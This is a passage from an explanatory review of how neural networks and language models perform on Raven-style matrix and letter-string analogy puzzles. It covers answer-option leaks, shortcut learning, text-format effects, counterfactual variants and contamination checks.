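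Two research teams pointed out this flaw in 2021. To show how much it mattered, researchers trained "context-blind" networks, which were given the answer options but not the grid. A blind version of ResNet scored 71.9%, and blind versions of CoPINet and SCL, two networks designed for matrices, each scored 94.2%. People who could see the whole puzzle averaged 84.4%.

All three networks scored higher without the grid than with the full puzzle. CoPINet had scored 91.4% with the grid, which had looked like superhuman reasoning. Its higher score without the grid means that the 91.4% was no evidence that CoPINet had used the grid, although it doesn't prove that CoPINet had ignored it.

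Barrett and colleagues had already run this check on PGM the year before RAVEN appeared. Their blind network scored 22.4%, well above the 12.5% expected from guessing, so PGM's options also leak a little information.

### Repairing the options

Both teams kept RAVEN's grids and replaced the answer options. For I-RAVEN (the "I" stands for "impartial"), the designers choose three attributes of the correct answer and pick one alternative value for each. The eight options are all the combinations of the original and alternative values. In the last column of the table, the alternatives are triangle, large and black. Each value appears in four options, so counting how often the values appear doesn't reveal the answer.

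The repair has a small drawback, at least in this example. A solver who has found the rules for shape and size but not for shade must choose among three options in the middle column (C, D and G) but only two in the last (C and D). Partial reasoning followed by a guess is therefore slightly more likely to succeed than before the repair.

The RAVEN-FAIR method starts with only the right answer. It repeatedly picks one of the options made so far, changes one attribute and adds the result, until there are eight. Some wrong options are therefore near-copies of other wrong options, which hides the right answer fairly well. But because the right answer is there from the start, it has the most chances to be copied, so a solver who sees many of these puzzles could still learn to favour the option with the most near-copies. A blind ResNet scored 17.2% on RAVEN-FAIR and about 12% on I-RAVEN, which is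 why Małkiński and Mańdziuk recommend I-RAVEN.

These are their figures for the three networks, before and after the repair.

| Network | RAVEN, options only | RAVEN, full puzzle | I-RAVEN, options only | I-RAVEN, full puzzle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet | 72% | 53% | 12% | 40% |
| CoPINet | 94% | 91% | 14% | 46% |
| SCL | 94% | 92% | 12% | 95% |

CoPINet's score fell by half on I-RAVEN, possibly in part because it explicitly compares the options with one another, which was enough to find the answer on the original RAVEN. SCL's score rose slightly. When SCL was given the options without the grid, it could only guess on I-RAVEN, so the full version must have been using the grid.

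SCL was certainly doing more than counting options, and it used only about 137,000 adjustable values, fewer than any other network Małkiński and Mańdziuk compared. But like WReN, it did much worse on puzzles that differed from its training data. In one set of tests on PGM, SCL scored 85.6% on the ordinary puzzles, 17.3% when the sizes and shades came from outside its training range, and 12.7% on unfamiliar rules about the shade of shapes. Repairing the options had removed one way to score well without the intended reasoning, but networks could still use others.

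Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020), in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, call such methods shortcuts, meaning decision rules that do well on standard tests but fail under harder conditions. They suggest that people and animals may learn shortcuts too. Weak solvers of Raven's matrices often do something similar when they work backwards from the options. One remedy is to remove the options, as Urgun and Arı (2025) did in *An Analysis of Architectural Impact on LLM-based Abstract Visual Reasoning*, where language models had to produce the missing cell themselves.

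### A network that never practised

All of these networks trained on matrices, so practice could explain much of their success. LaMa is an inpainting network, which fills in a masked part of a picture to fit what surrounds it. It trained only on natural scenes but reached human-level scores on a short form of Raven's Advanced matrices, so practice on matrices can't explain its success. Małkiński and Mańdziuk describe earlier work by Hua and Kunda in 2020, in which an image generator trained on real-world pictures produced valid cells for Raven-style puzzles.

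The test may need less reasoning than psychologists supposed. If a network can get the right answer by continuing a visual pattern, perhaps many items require only that. The older image-based programs support this interpretation, because they also did well by transforming and comparing pictures. Some Raven items look like inpainting tasks, with a piece cut out of a single continuous pattern, but these are among the easier ones, and the Advanced test is meant to be hard.

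The other reading is that a network may learn something general about patterns by filling in pictures. To complete a photograph of a building with a patch missing, a network has to detect that the windows repeat and shrink with distance. Those regularities are similar to the matrix rules "constant" and "progression". If a network learned to use them across millions of scenes and then applied what it had learned to abstract drawings, that would be the kind of transfer that WReN and SCL failed to make.

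The two readings are compatible, and we can't tell from the total score which is right. The pattern of errors would help more. If LaMa fails mainly where the matching figures look different, as in the XOR-like items that FAIRAVEN couldn't solve, it is probably continuing visible patterns. If it solves those too, and keeps solving them when the figures change but the rule stays the same, the second reading becomes much more likely. I suspect the first reading is right for the easier items, but I'm unsure about the rest.

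A correct answer does not show how a program produced it. FAIRAVEN matched the median student, and CoPINet's 91% score could have come from counting. Yang and Kunda add that a machine may get the same score as a person for a different reason, so it may not have the other abilities that usually go with that score in people.

The problem remained when language models replaced these specialised networks. *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning* (2025) examines a related family of grid puzzles, on which models such as OpenAI's o3 had scored well. It reports finding no earlier study that checked whether the models used the intended rules or relied on shortcuts.

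## How well do language models solve matrices written as text?

In 2022, GPT-3 did better than the average college student on one set of text matrices without being given any solved examples. On another set, the same version of GPT-3 got fewer than half the answers right. Differences in how researchers write the puzzles and collect the answers seem to explain much of the gap, so a score means little without those details. Much of the careful work on text matrices used GPT-3 and GPT-4, which are long out of date.

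### GPT-3 and forty students

GPT-3 beat the students on the Digit Matrices of Webb and colleagues. Here is an invented puzzle of the same kind.

| | Column 1 | Column 2 | Column 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Row 1 | 3 2 | 4 5 | 5 9 |
| Row 2 | 6 5 | 7 9 | 8 2 |
| Row 3 | 1 9 | 2 2 | ? |

The left digit goes up by one along each row, and the right digits in each row are 2, 5 and 9 in some order. The answer is "3 5". The rules are the same as in the earlier puzzle whose answer was three squares, but the left digit replaces the number of figures and the right digit replaces their shape.

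The main experiment used 32 subtypes of puzzle. Some had one, two or three such rules, each tied to a fixed position in the cell, and the others had a single logical rule. In half of the logical puzzles, matching digits were in the same position in their cells. In the other half, the designers shuffled the digits, so the solver had to search for the matches.

GPT-3 received each grid as lines of text that stopped just after the opening bracket of the missing cell. It got no instructions, and its answer was whatever it wrote before closing the bracket. It attempted 40 puzzles of each subtype. Forty undergraduates each attempted one puzzle of each subtype, after reading instructions and seeing an easy example. They wrote their own answer, then picked from eight options. Webb and colleagues excluded three other students who got almost everything wrong, which raised the human average slightly.

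GPT-3 beat the students' average on every type of puzzle. Webb and colleagues found that its odds of a right answer (the chance of being right divided by the chance of being wrong) were 1.88 times the students' when writing answers and 6.27 times when choosing them. On a puzzle that half the students solve, those ratios would give GPT-3 a 65% chance of being right when writing and an 86% chance when choosing. The odds ratios are rough estimates, with 95% confidence intervals of 1.21 to 2.91 for writing and 3.28 to 11.99 for choosing. Some students did better than GPT-3, and one got every puzzle right.

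The ratio of 1.88 is probably the fairer comparison. Students who had to choose saw all eight options together, including wrong ones designed to be tempting, such as the right digits in the wrong order. For GPT-3, the researchers added each option to the grid separately and counted the one it assigned the highest probability as its choice.

### Did GPT-3 find the same puzzles hard?

Across the 32 subtypes, GPT-3's scores had a correlation of 0.39 with the students' scores, so the two shared only about 15% of their variation. Chance must have weakened the correlation, because each subtype's scores are based on just 40 answers from GPT-3 and 40 from the students.

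Webb and colleagues also looked at which features made puzzles harder. In this table, a ratio below 1 means the feature lowered the odds of a right answer.

| Feature | Students | GPT-3 |
|---|---|---|
| A two-rule puzzle includes a progression | 0.41 | 0.07 |
| A three-rule puzzle has one more distinct rule | 0.61 | 0.25 |
| A logical puzzle has shuffled digits | 0.52 | 0.06 |

Webb and colleagues see these shared difficulties as signs of a human-like process. The features affected students and GPT-3 in the same direction, but they affected GPT-3 much more. If a student and GPT-3 each had a 90% chance of solving a logical puzzle with aligned digits, shuffling the digits would lower the student's chance to about 82% and GPT-3's to about 35%. Part of this difference may be a statistical artefact, because pooling people of different ability makes the effect on them look smaller, but this probably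 doesn't explain all of it.

In a second experiment, GPT-3 and a new group of 47 students worked through puzzles in order of difficulty, with GPT-3's earlier answers left in its prompt. Both did well even on puzzles with five rules, apparently because they carried over what they had found in simpler ones. But both did worse on progressions that came straight after distribution-of-three puzzles, in which every row contains the same three digits. Webb and colleagues think they were mistaking one rule for the other. For example, if the first row is 3, 5, 7 and the last begins 5, 7, a solver who expects the same digits to return will write 3 instead of 9. This shared error is more informative than a shared ranking of difficulty, though a system that merely repeats recent patterns would also make it.

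The researchers also tried older versions of GPT-3, and one with extra training on computer code did well on the Digit Matrices. They think the code was the likely reason, because code also consists of simple characters in regular arrangements. If so, part of GPT-3's skill came from training on similar material, even if the individual puzzles were new. Lewis and Mitchell's altered puzzles test that possibility more directly.

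The basic result on matrices has held up in another company's model. Gregor de Varda, Saponaro and Marelli (2025), in *A Replication with Open-weights Alternatives*, gave the same Digit Matrices to Mixtral-8x7B, a model anyone can download. The effects had the same direction as in the original study and were again statistically significant. GPT-3 had also beaten students on letter-string puzzles, but Mixtral did not. The replication is weaker evidence about how models do on new puzzles, because Webb and colleagues had put theirs online, where a later model could have trained on them.

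### RAVEN puzzles in numbers

Hu and colleagues took puzzles from RAVEN, an existing picture-based dataset, and described each cell in numbers. They used the number of sides for shape, a decimal for size and another number for shade. A program read these values from the dataset's records, so the model received a perfect description of every cell.

The model didn't have to write an answer. Hu and colleagues completed the grid with each of the eight options in turn and chose the option y that gave the highest value of

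(1 / |L|) × log Pr( L(m₁₁, …, m₃₂, y) )

Here m₁₁ to m₃₂ are the eight visible cells, L is the text describing them and the option, and |L| is its length in tokens. Pr is the probability the model assigns to L, which is the product of the probabilities of each token given the tokens before it. The logarithm turns this product into a sum, and dividing by |L| gives an average per token. Without the division, longer options would tend to score lower, because each extra token multiplies the probability by a number below 1.

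Suppose two completed grids are the same length and differ only in the last token. If the model gives that token a probability of 0.6 in the first grid and 0.1 in the second, the first option counts as the model's answer. Under this method, the model can't give an invalid answer. It also can't compare the options, so it can't use the counting trick that worked on the original RAVEN.

GPT-3 scored 77.2% on the simplest layout, which has one figure per cell. Its score depended heavily on how the figures were described. The best score of any model was 51.8% when Hu and colleagues replaced the numbers in the descriptions with random words, and 28.2% when they drew the figures with keyboard characters.

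The fall in scores with random words isn't necessarily a failure of reasoning. A solver can still notice that a word repeats, but nothing indicates that one word stands for a larger size than another, so neither a person nor a model can detect progressions or sums. The keyboard drawings keep that information, but a solver has to extract it from the arrangement of the characters. GPT-3's low score on the drawings suggests that it depended on someone else having extracted the information.

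### How much did the grid matter?

Hu and colleagues also removed the first two rows, leaving only the unfinished third. The rules should then be almost impossible to work out, except by a lucky guess, such as continuing 1, 2 with 3. The table compares GPT-3's scores on this version with its scores on the full puzzles. The "split" column shows its scores when each attribute was given in a separate prompt.

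| Layout | Last row only | Full puzzle | Full puzzle, I-RAVEN | Full puzzle, split | People, with pictures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One figure | 36.8% | 77.2% | 80.8% | 80.0% | 95.6% |
| Two-by-two grid | 54.0% | 78.0% | 56.4% | 87.8% | 81.8% |
| Three-by-three grid | 73.0% | 86.4% | 56.6% | 93.2% | 79.6% |
| Left and right | 14.0% | 54.2% | 65.6% | 77.6% | 86.4% |
| Up and down | 12.4% | 53.6% | 67.6% | 78.0% | 81.8% |
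| One figure inside another | 19.6% | 64.8% | 81.8% | 82.8% | 86.4% |
| Grid inside a figure | 32.0% | 74.8% | 71.4% | 92.6% | 81.8% |

On the three-by-three layout, GPT-3 scored 86.4% with the full puzzle, which appears to be above the human score, and 73.0% with only the last row. Guessing would give 12.5%. Most of its score on the full puzzle may therefore have had little to do with the rules. Hu and colleagues suggest that the model had useful prior knowledge. It may, for instance, have favoured cells that looked like their neighbours. Hu and colleagues also question whether such puzzles are as free of prior knowledge as people assume.

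They repeated the tests on I-RAVEN to check whether RAVEN's flawed answer options explained the results, and report similar trends. The average was 69.9% on RAVEN and 68.6% on I-RAVEN. But scores on the two grid layouts fell by more than 20 points, to well below the human scores, while scores on the layouts with two separate figures improved. The original options seem to have helped GPT-3 on the layouts where it had appeared to beat people.

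The full grid helped on the other layouts. On the left-and-right puzzles, GPT-3 scored close to chance with only the last row and 40 points higher with all three, so it must have been using something in the first two rows.

The human scores are also an imperfect comparison. Hu and colleagues acknowledge that the people had some training on the task and saw pictures, while GPT-3 had no training on it and was given numbers.

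### What splitting a puzzle does for the solver

Splitting raised GPT-3's average from 69.9% to 84.6%, about the same as the human average. To see why it helps, take the earlier puzzle with the answer "three squares". Split by attribute, it becomes two puzzles:

| Puzzle | Row 1 | Row 2 | Row 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number | 1, 2, 3 | 1, 2, 3 | 1, 2, ? |
| Shape | circle, square, triangle | square, triangle, circle | triangle, circle, ? |

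The model scores each answer option on number in one prompt and on shape in another, and a program adds up the scores, so each prompt is a one-rule puzzle. This removes the need to separate the rules for number and shape, keep track of one while finding the other, and combine the results. Those steps make up most of goal management in the two-process theory of Carpenter and colleagues. The students they tested made far fewer errors on one-rule puzzles than on puzzles with several rules, so a person would presumably benefit from the same help.

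For the grid layouts, the program also counted the figures in each cell and supplied a map of which positions they filled.

Small models gained the most from the split. A version of the open model OPT with 1.3 billion adjustable values, fewer than a hundredth of GPT-3's, rose from 37.0% to 72.4%, slightly better than GPT-3 did on whole puzzles. Hu and colleagues compare this to relieving a limited working memory. They also concede that the split arguably does some of the reasoning, because nobody could tell from a single puzzle that its attributes are independent. They defend it on the grounds that shape, size and number are very natural ways to divide up a picture. I agree, but people who take the test still have to find the relevant divisions themselves.

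Splitting the puzzles by attribute also helped GPT-4. In *I-RAVEN-X*, Camposampiero, Hersche and colleagues (2025) tested it on I-RAVEN puzzles in the simplest layout, with one figure per cell. GPT-4 scored 93.2% with the split and 74.8% without it, with seven attempts per prompt in both cases. OpenAI's o3-mini, which writes out reasoning before it answers, nearly matched the higher score without the split, reaching 92.6% from a single prompt containing the whole puzzle. DeepSeek's R1, another model of that kind, scored 80.6%.

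### Why did another study find much lower scores?

Gendron, Witbrock and colleagues (2023) used the same one-figure layout from RAVEN in *Large Language Models Are Not Strong Abstract Reasoners* and reached a much more negative conclusion. They described the cells in either ordinary sentences or symbols and asked for a direct answer. The model had to either choose from eight options listed in the prompt or produce the missing cell itself.

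| Model | Options, sentences | Options, symbols | No options, sentences | No options, symbols |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 69.7% | 53.5% | 41.0% | 33.0% |
| GPT-3 (text-davinci-003) | 46.1% | 45.2% | 34.3% | 23.4% |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 27.6% | 31.5% | 22.6% | 16.1% |
| LLaMA2-7B | 2.6% | 14.9% | 0.0% | 0.1% |

Asking the models to reason step by step before answering didn't help overall. Hu and colleagues had reported 77.2% accuracy for a slightly older version of GPT-3 on the same layout, about 30 points higher than Gendron and colleagues found with answer options.

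The gap is probably partly due to how the two teams collected answers. Hu and colleagues compared the probabilities of the eight options, so they always got one of them as the answer. Gendron and colleagues needed the model to write a valid answer, and a model that rambled or continued the list of examples got no credit. This explains how LLaMA2-7B could score 2.6%, well below chance. A score that low shows that the model didn't follow the format, but it is very little evidence of whether the model could find the rules.

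Format can't be the whole explanation, though. Webb and colleagues also had GPT-3 write its own answers, using the version in the second row of the table, and it beat the students. But a Digit Matrices answer is only a few digits long, whereas a RAVEN answer needs the right shape, size and shade. Some Digit Matrices puzzles have a single rule, and none include arithmetic, which Hu and colleagues found to be the hardest RAVEN rule for GPT-3.

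The wording of the descriptions also matters. GPT-4 lost 16 points when symbols replaced sentences, while GPT-3.5-Turbo gained about four. Neither study varied the scoring, wording and options one at a time, so we can't say how much each affected the scores. GPT-3 could probably find many of the rules but needed a convenient format to answer correctly. The title of Gendron and colleagues' paper therefore goes further than their evidence on matrices, and Hu and colleagues' best scores don't establish human-level reasoning.

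Gendron and colleagues also trained LLaMA2 on their text version of RAVEN. Its score with answer options rose from 13.5% to 97.7%, but it reached only 55.7% on puzzles with four figures per cell and 53.6% on those with one figure inside another. The older image networks showed much the same pattern after training.

### Newer models

Haznitrama and colleagues tested models from 2025 on 200 new text matrices. Each cell holds a string of characters, with one rule for the rows and another for the columns. A rule might be that the strings get two characters longer at each step, or that they contain an even number of vowels. Nine adults also tried 15 puzzles in each answer format.

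| Solver | Choosing from eight options | Writing an answer |
|---|---|---|
| People | 43.0% | 44.4% |
| GPT-5 | 54.0% | 60.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 56.0% | 38.5% |
| Grok 4 Fast | 69.0% | 55.5% |

All three models beat the human average when choosing an answer, and two did when writing one. That average is only a rough guide because it comes from nine people, whose scores varied widely. The researchers switched off reasoning for Claude Sonnet 4 and Grok 4 Fast because they otherwise used up their output limits.

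These scores don't show that GPT-5 was worse at matrices than GPT-3, because GPT-5's puzzles were different and people found them very hard. Their rules are also unlike Raven's because they depend on spelling and character types. A language model reads tokens that may each cover several characters, so it can have trouble counting the vowels in a string for reasons unrelated to finding rules.

The answer format still made a difference. Claude Sonnet 4 lost 17.5 points when it had to write its answer. GPT-5 gained 6.5, although a gain that small could be due to chance. Developers have since replaced all these models with stronger ones, so the scores are best treated as a minimum for what current models can do.

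### Does a text version measure the same ability?

Webb and colleagues accept that their puzzles leave out part of Raven's test. Because the digits are "already parsed and disentangled", solvers don't have to pick out the objects in a drawing or separate shape from size. They argue that the puzzles keep the core of the task, which is inferring abstract rules. Their main evidence is that their 40 students had average error rates close to those of 80 people who had taken Raven's Standard test in an earlier study. This was true for one-rule, two-rule and logical puzzles; the Standard test has no three-rule puzzles. *On the use of foundation models in cognitive science* (2026), which uses the Digit Matrices as its main example, says more cautiously that the text "(arguably)" preserves the demands of fluid reasoning.

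Similar averages are weak evidence that two tests measure the same thing, since a spelling test and an arithmetic test can both average 70%. A better check would be to give both versions to the same people and see whether those who do well on one also do well on the other. They probably would, because people's Raven scores correlate with their scores on letter series and other tests without pictures.

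Turning matrices into text can produce a much harder test for people, however. Haznitrama and colleagues' participants got fewer than half of the string puzzles right, while people in an earlier study scored over 80% on RAVEN's picture puzzles. The rules also differed, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of text.

The more serious objection is that text and pictures could differ in difficulty for a model even though they are equally difficult for people. People recognize shapes so easily that replacing pictures with text hardly changes their scores. A model may find recognizing shapes very hard, and models that accept both formats do tend to score lower on pictures.

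Separating the attributes also takes some reasoning. In Raven's harder items, the solver has to work out which figures correspond, and Fox and Mitchum found that generations differ mainly in this skill. In the Digit Matrices, the correspondence is usually obvious, since the left digit always goes with the other left digits. The shuffled logical puzzles are the exception. The solver has to find the matching digits, and GPT-3's odds of success fell steeply on these puzzles. That drop is a good reason to think the text format had made the other puzzles easier by showing which digits correspond.

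Camposampiero and colleagues tried to simulate imperfect vision in text matrices. They started from longer puzzles, with ten cells in a row and a thousand possible values, on which o3-mini scored 81.0% and R1 82.8%. They then added ten irrelevant attributes to each cell and replaced each exact value with a spread of probabilities over neighbouring values. Scores fell to 17.0% for o3-mini and about 23% for R1, not far above guessing. Either change alone lowered scores far less. The test is harsher than a real matrix, because a person can see a printed triangle clearly, but it shows how much these two models relied on clean descriptions.

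Webb and colleagues also take GPT-3's success with digits as evidence of the core abilities behind analogy in general, because people who are good at analogies in one format, such as words, shapes or numbers, tend to be good at them in the others. But that pattern need not hold for models. In their own supplementary results, the version of GPT-3 with extra training on code did well on the Digit Matrices but scored close to chance on analogies between words.

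## Do the scores hold when the puzzles are changed?

Whether the scores hold depends on the change. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 solved text matrices about as well when symbols replaced the digits, but their scores fell from 81% to 48% when the blank moved away from its usual corner. People coped with both changes. The fall suggests the models had learned something narrower than the rules, although there are other explanations. Newer models may do better.

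### Why change a puzzle?

Here is the digit puzzle from the previous section, with a different cell missing.

| | Column 1 | Column 2 | Column 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Row 1 | 3 2 | 4 5 | 5 9 |
| Row 2 | ? | 7 9 | 8 2 |
| Row 3 | 1 9 | 2 2 | 3 5 |

The rules are the same as before, so the missing cell is "6 5". A solver who has worked out the rules from the grid (rule induction) can fill in any cell.

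Another solver might use a routine that works only when the blank is in the corner, such as adding one to the last left digit in the text. That routine gets the left digit right in the original puzzle, but here it gives 4, which is wrong.

An altered puzzle is a fair test only if the reasoning is about as hard as before. Researchers usually check this by giving the altered puzzles to people as well.

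### Moving the blank

Lewis and Mitchell tested this with the Digit Matrices, on which GPT-3 had beaten college students. GPT-3 was no longer available, so they used GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. They also recruited 301 people online. Each person saw an easy example with its solution and then wrote answers to ten puzzles, all of the same kind.

| Solver | Original puzzles | Blank moved | Symbols instead of digits |
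|---|---|---|---|
| People | 72% | 77% | 70% |
| GPT-3.5 | 81% | 48% | 79% |
| GPT-4 | 81% | 48% | 79% |

Both models scored about nine points higher than people on the original puzzles but 29 points lower when the blank was moved. Different people took each version, so the small human gain may only reflect differences between the groups. Even if the same people had taken both versions, their scores probably wouldn't have fallen as much as the models' did.

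Moving the blank can add some work. In an OR puzzle, the third cell contains everything in the other two. If a row reads "?, 3, 1 3", the missing cell could be "1" or "1 3", and the solver has to check the column to decide. But the models' scores also fell steeply on puzzles with a single, non-logical rule, which don't have this ambiguity.

The results on the symbol puzzles are evidence in the models' favour, because a model that had memorized particular grids of digits should have done badly when symbols replaced the digits. The test was somewhat narrower than the original. Symbols have no natural order, so Lewis and Mitchell had to leave out progressions, which had been especially hard for GPT-3. Models also did slightly worse with symbols on the logical puzzles, as people did on the puzzles with three rules. Still, both models could evidently track which items repeat and which are missing,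 even when the items were unfamiliar. What they had learned seems to have depended more on the layout than on the digits.

### Why did the models fail?

Lewis and Mitchell interpret the drop in scores as a sign that the models lack robust abstract reasoning. They had checked whether the models understood the new format by showing them one simple grid nine times, with the blank in a different place each time, and asking where the missing element was. GPT-4 was right all nine times and GPT-3.5 six times. Nine trials on one grid is a small check, but the two models then got almost the same score on the real puzzles, so trouble finding the blank probably wasn't the main cause of the drop.

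A habit of continuing text could also explain the fall. In the original puzzles, the missing cell comes at the end of the grid, so a model trained to predict the next token can answer by continuing the text. When the blank is in the middle, the model has to fill an earlier gap instead. It might infer the rules correctly and still produce whatever would follow the last cell. This can't fully explain the results, since the models still got nearly half of the altered puzzles right. It would help to know how the scores varied with the position of the blank, but Lewis and Mitchell break them down by the number of rules instead.

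The models also had little chance to reason before answering. Lewis and Mitchell told them to give "ONLY the answer as briefly as possible" and cut off each reply at its first closing bracket, whereas a person can study the grid for as long as they like. The demand for brevity may not have lowered the scores by itself, because two of the other three prompts that Lewis and Mitchell tried left it out and worked less well. But they didn't ask the model to write out its reasoning in any of the four prompts. This was deliberate, because they were testing a claim about simple prompts. The result is therefore a fair reply to the original claim about GPT-3, but weaker evidence of what a model can do under better conditions.

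One experiment could separate the three explanations. Researchers would list each cell with its row and column, for example "row 2, column 3: 8 2", instead of writing the grid in its usual order. They could then put the missing cell last in the text, regardless of its position in the grid. They would run each puzzle twice, once asking for a direct answer and once letting the model write out its steps.

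- If listing the missing cell last brings direct answers back to about 80%, the models were mainly continuing text.
- If the order makes no difference but written steps help, the models needed more room to work.
- If neither helps, a failure of abstraction becomes the most likely explanation.

Allowing written steps without changing the order would be less informative, because a model could use them to rewrite the grid with the missing cell at the end. The researchers should also ask for the rule, to distinguish a model that states the right rule but fills in the wrong digit from one that never found the rule. *Do AI Models Perform Human-like Abstract Reasoning Across Modalities?* (2025) does much of this with related grid puzzles. It examines the rules that models and people state as well as their answers, and varies how much reasoning the models can do and whether they can run code.

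It is unclear whether anyone has repeated the moved-blank test on newer models. Scores on newer matrix tests don't show whether these models can handle a moved blank. For example, in the prompt for their text matrices, Haznitrama and colleagues told the models that the bottom-right cell was missing and listed the kinds of rule to look for, such as progressions and odd or even counts. The list put the models in much the same position as the pupils who watched a video about the rules before taking Raven's test. Lewis and Mitchell narrowed their own claim by replacing "Large Language Models" with "GPT Models" in the title of the journal version, *Evaluating the Robustness of Analogical Reasoning in GPT Models* (2025).

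### The dispute over shuffled alphabets

There is more evidence on letter strings, another kind of puzzle from the original GPT-3 study. If "a b c d" becomes "a b c e", what should "i j k l" become? Most people answer "i j k m", because the last letter changes to the next one in the alphabet.

Hodel and West (2024), in *Response*, shuffled the alphabet used in these puzzles, so that it began "x y l k w b f z t n j r q a", and made some of the steps two letters long instead of one. In the new alphabet, if "x y l k" becomes "x y l b", then "t n j r" should become "t n j a". They gave the changed puzzles to GPT-3 and 121 undergraduates. The students did about as well as on the ordinary puzzles, while GPT-3 got fewer than 10% right on four of the six types. It did well only on removing a repeated letter and on sorting, where every letter of the answer is already in the question.

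Hodel and West conclude that GPT-3's earlier success probably came from its training data. Webb and colleagues had conceded that letter-string puzzles appear on a number of websites, and when Hodel and West asked ChatGPT for an example, it produced one. This evidence is only circumstantial, since ChatGPT had trained on more data than GPT-3. Hodel and West also suggest that GPT-3 and people may find the same puzzles hard because people write down fewer solutions to hard puzzles, so a model has fewer to learn from. This would weaken one of the main arguments for a human-like process in GPT-3, though it doesn't easily explain shared difficulties on puzzles that were really new.

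The original team replied in *Evidence from counterfactual tasks supports emergent analogical reasoning in large language models* (Webb, Holyoak and Lu, 2025) that the altered puzzles had tested the wrong thing. They argue that solving the puzzles requires converting the letters of a shuffled alphabet into positions in a list, and that language models are bad at counting. GPT-4 solved 21.7% of the puzzles by itself, but did about as well as people when it could write and run code. It mostly used the code to look up each letter's position, without being told to. The same system scored 22.5% when the researchers told it not to run code, so the code seems to have made the difference. Letting GPT-4 write out its reasoning without code also helped, but less.

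Lewis and Mitchell answer that solving these puzzles doesn't require knowing that "b" is the sixth letter, only understanding what "next" means and looking at the alphabet in the prompt. Their checks give this some support, since GPT-4 named the next letter of a shuffled alphabet correctly every time and the previous letter at least 97% of the time. But on the simplest letter strings, across all the alphabets they used, GPT-4 scored 45%, compared with 75% for people.

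But the solver first has to see how far apart "k" and "b" are, which is a somewhat different skill from naming the next letter. Webb and colleagues tested this directly, and GPT-4 identified the distance between two letters only 10.8% of the time, even though it could move on by one letter when told to. Whether that is a failure of counting or of abstraction depends partly on definitions, because recognizing the relation between two items is a large part of what an analogy test is supposed to measure.

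The success with code can also be read in two ways, because the code turned an unfamiliar alphabet into ordinary numbers, which a model has seen many times. Webb and colleagues accept this but point out that people also solve problems by restating them in familiar terms, and that GPT-4 did so without help. This is a reasonable defence of the whole system, including the code, but it is less clear what it shows about the model alone. It also doesn't explain the fall on matrices, since a grid has only nine cells and GPT-4 could already find the blank.

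### Newer models

The best newer models do very well with the same shuffled alphabet. *Alphabet-Sequence Analogical Reasoning Across Large Language Models* (Long, Xu and Parhi, 2026) tested five of them on 1,200 puzzles each.

| Model | Steps of one letter | Steps of two letters |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, high reasoning effort | 99.2% | 97.3% |
| Kimi-K3 | 90.5% | 85.3% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 80.7% | 76.0% |
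| Qwen3.8-27B | 64.3% | 62.7% |
| GLM-5.3 | 58.7% | 29.5% |

People in the study by Webb and colleagues scored 51.5% with steps of two letters, so four of the five models beat them. Those people did much worse than Hodel and West's students, so how easy people find the task depends on who is tested. At its lowest reasoning setting, GPT-5.4 still got 89.3% right with steps of one letter. Shuffling the alphabet is no longer a general obstacle for language models, and GPT-4's failure should no longer be cited as a limit of the technology.

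The weaker models still have odd gaps. When they had to repair a sequence that moved in steps of two and had one wrong letter, Qwen3.8-27B got only 3% right and GLM-5.3 got 7%. A solver that understood alphabetical order should be able to use it to repair sequences as well as extend them, although repairing one requires finding the error first.

Other studies found that unfamiliar material affected models more than people. *Can Large Language Models generalize analogy solving like children can?* (2024) reports that adults and children did about equally well with Latin letters, Greek letters and symbols. Every model's score fell from Latin to Greek and again with symbols, including that of GPT-4o, which had matched adults on the Latin alphabet. *The Riddle Riddle* (2026) tested nine models, including GPT-5.4, on riddles and concludes that they respond to how a problem looks rather than what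 it requires. The researchers ran all nine without extended reasoning, so this result could be compatible with GPT-5.4's high scores on letter strings. In interviews for Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026), researchers on both sides of the debate accepted that failures in some models may not carry over to the newest ones.

Current models are probably also better at puzzles with the blank moved, given how much they have improved on letter strings. But this is a guess, because a model can get better at unfamiliar alphabets without getting better at filling gaps in a grid.

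### Contamination

GPT-5.4's near-perfect score is also open to question, because Long and colleagues used only one alphabet, which Hodel and West had already put online in 2023. A model trained later may have seen the alphabet, the puzzles and the long argument about them, although the test was supposed to be unlike anything in the training data.

This is an example of contamination, which means that the model's training data included test items or close variants of them. Contamination is hard to rule out because a search for exact copies would miss a puzzle with the same rules but different shapes.

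Researchers can still look for signs of contamination. In an earlier draft of their reply, Webb, Holyoak and Lu (2024) made a second shuffled alphabet, and GPT-4 with code did about as well on it as on the first. They also tried a version of GPT-4 whose training data ended in April 2023, before Hodel and West published their puzzles. Without code, it did about as badly as the later version. So contamination probably doesn't explain these results. The first check would be easy to repeat on GPT-5.4, since making a new alphabet takes seconds.

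The more thorough solution is to generate new puzzles for every test. Yang, Chen and colleagues (2025) did this for DRE-Bench in *Truly Assessing Fluid Intelligence of Large Language Models through Dynamic Reasoning Evaluation*. The model sees a few pairs of grids, before and after some change, and has to apply the same change to a new grid. The grids are made of numbers that stand for colours. This format differs from a Raven-style matrix, but the solver still has to infer a rule from examples.

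For each of 36 tasks, the designers wrote two short programs, a generator that makes a starting grid and a solver that applies the task's rule to produce the right answer. In one task, an object moves to the right, and the generator can vary the distance from 1 cell to 30. The programs can produce unlimited puzzles, so a model can't have memorized them all, and every answer follows the rule. The designers can also make a puzzle harder without changing the rule.

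Yang and colleagues sorted the tasks into four levels, based on a theory of how hard different kinds of rule are for people. These are the average scores of four models from 2024 and 2025.

| Model | Size, number and shape | Movement and symmetry | Sorting and planning | Physical concepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1 | 62% | 59% | 29% | 3% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 58% | 63% | 36% | 1% |
| Claude 3.7 | 59% | 58% | 44% | 8% |
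| GPT-4o | 51% | 10% | 8% | 0% |

The individual puzzles are new, but like the Digit Matrices they use familiar kinds of rule. Rotation and reflection are standard textbook geometry, and a model trained on the generator's output could learn the patterns in it, much as the older image networks did with PGM. The rules at the hardest level involve gravity, the reflection of light and the expansion of heated objects, so that level presumably rewards some knowledge of physics, which a fluid test is supposed to avoid.

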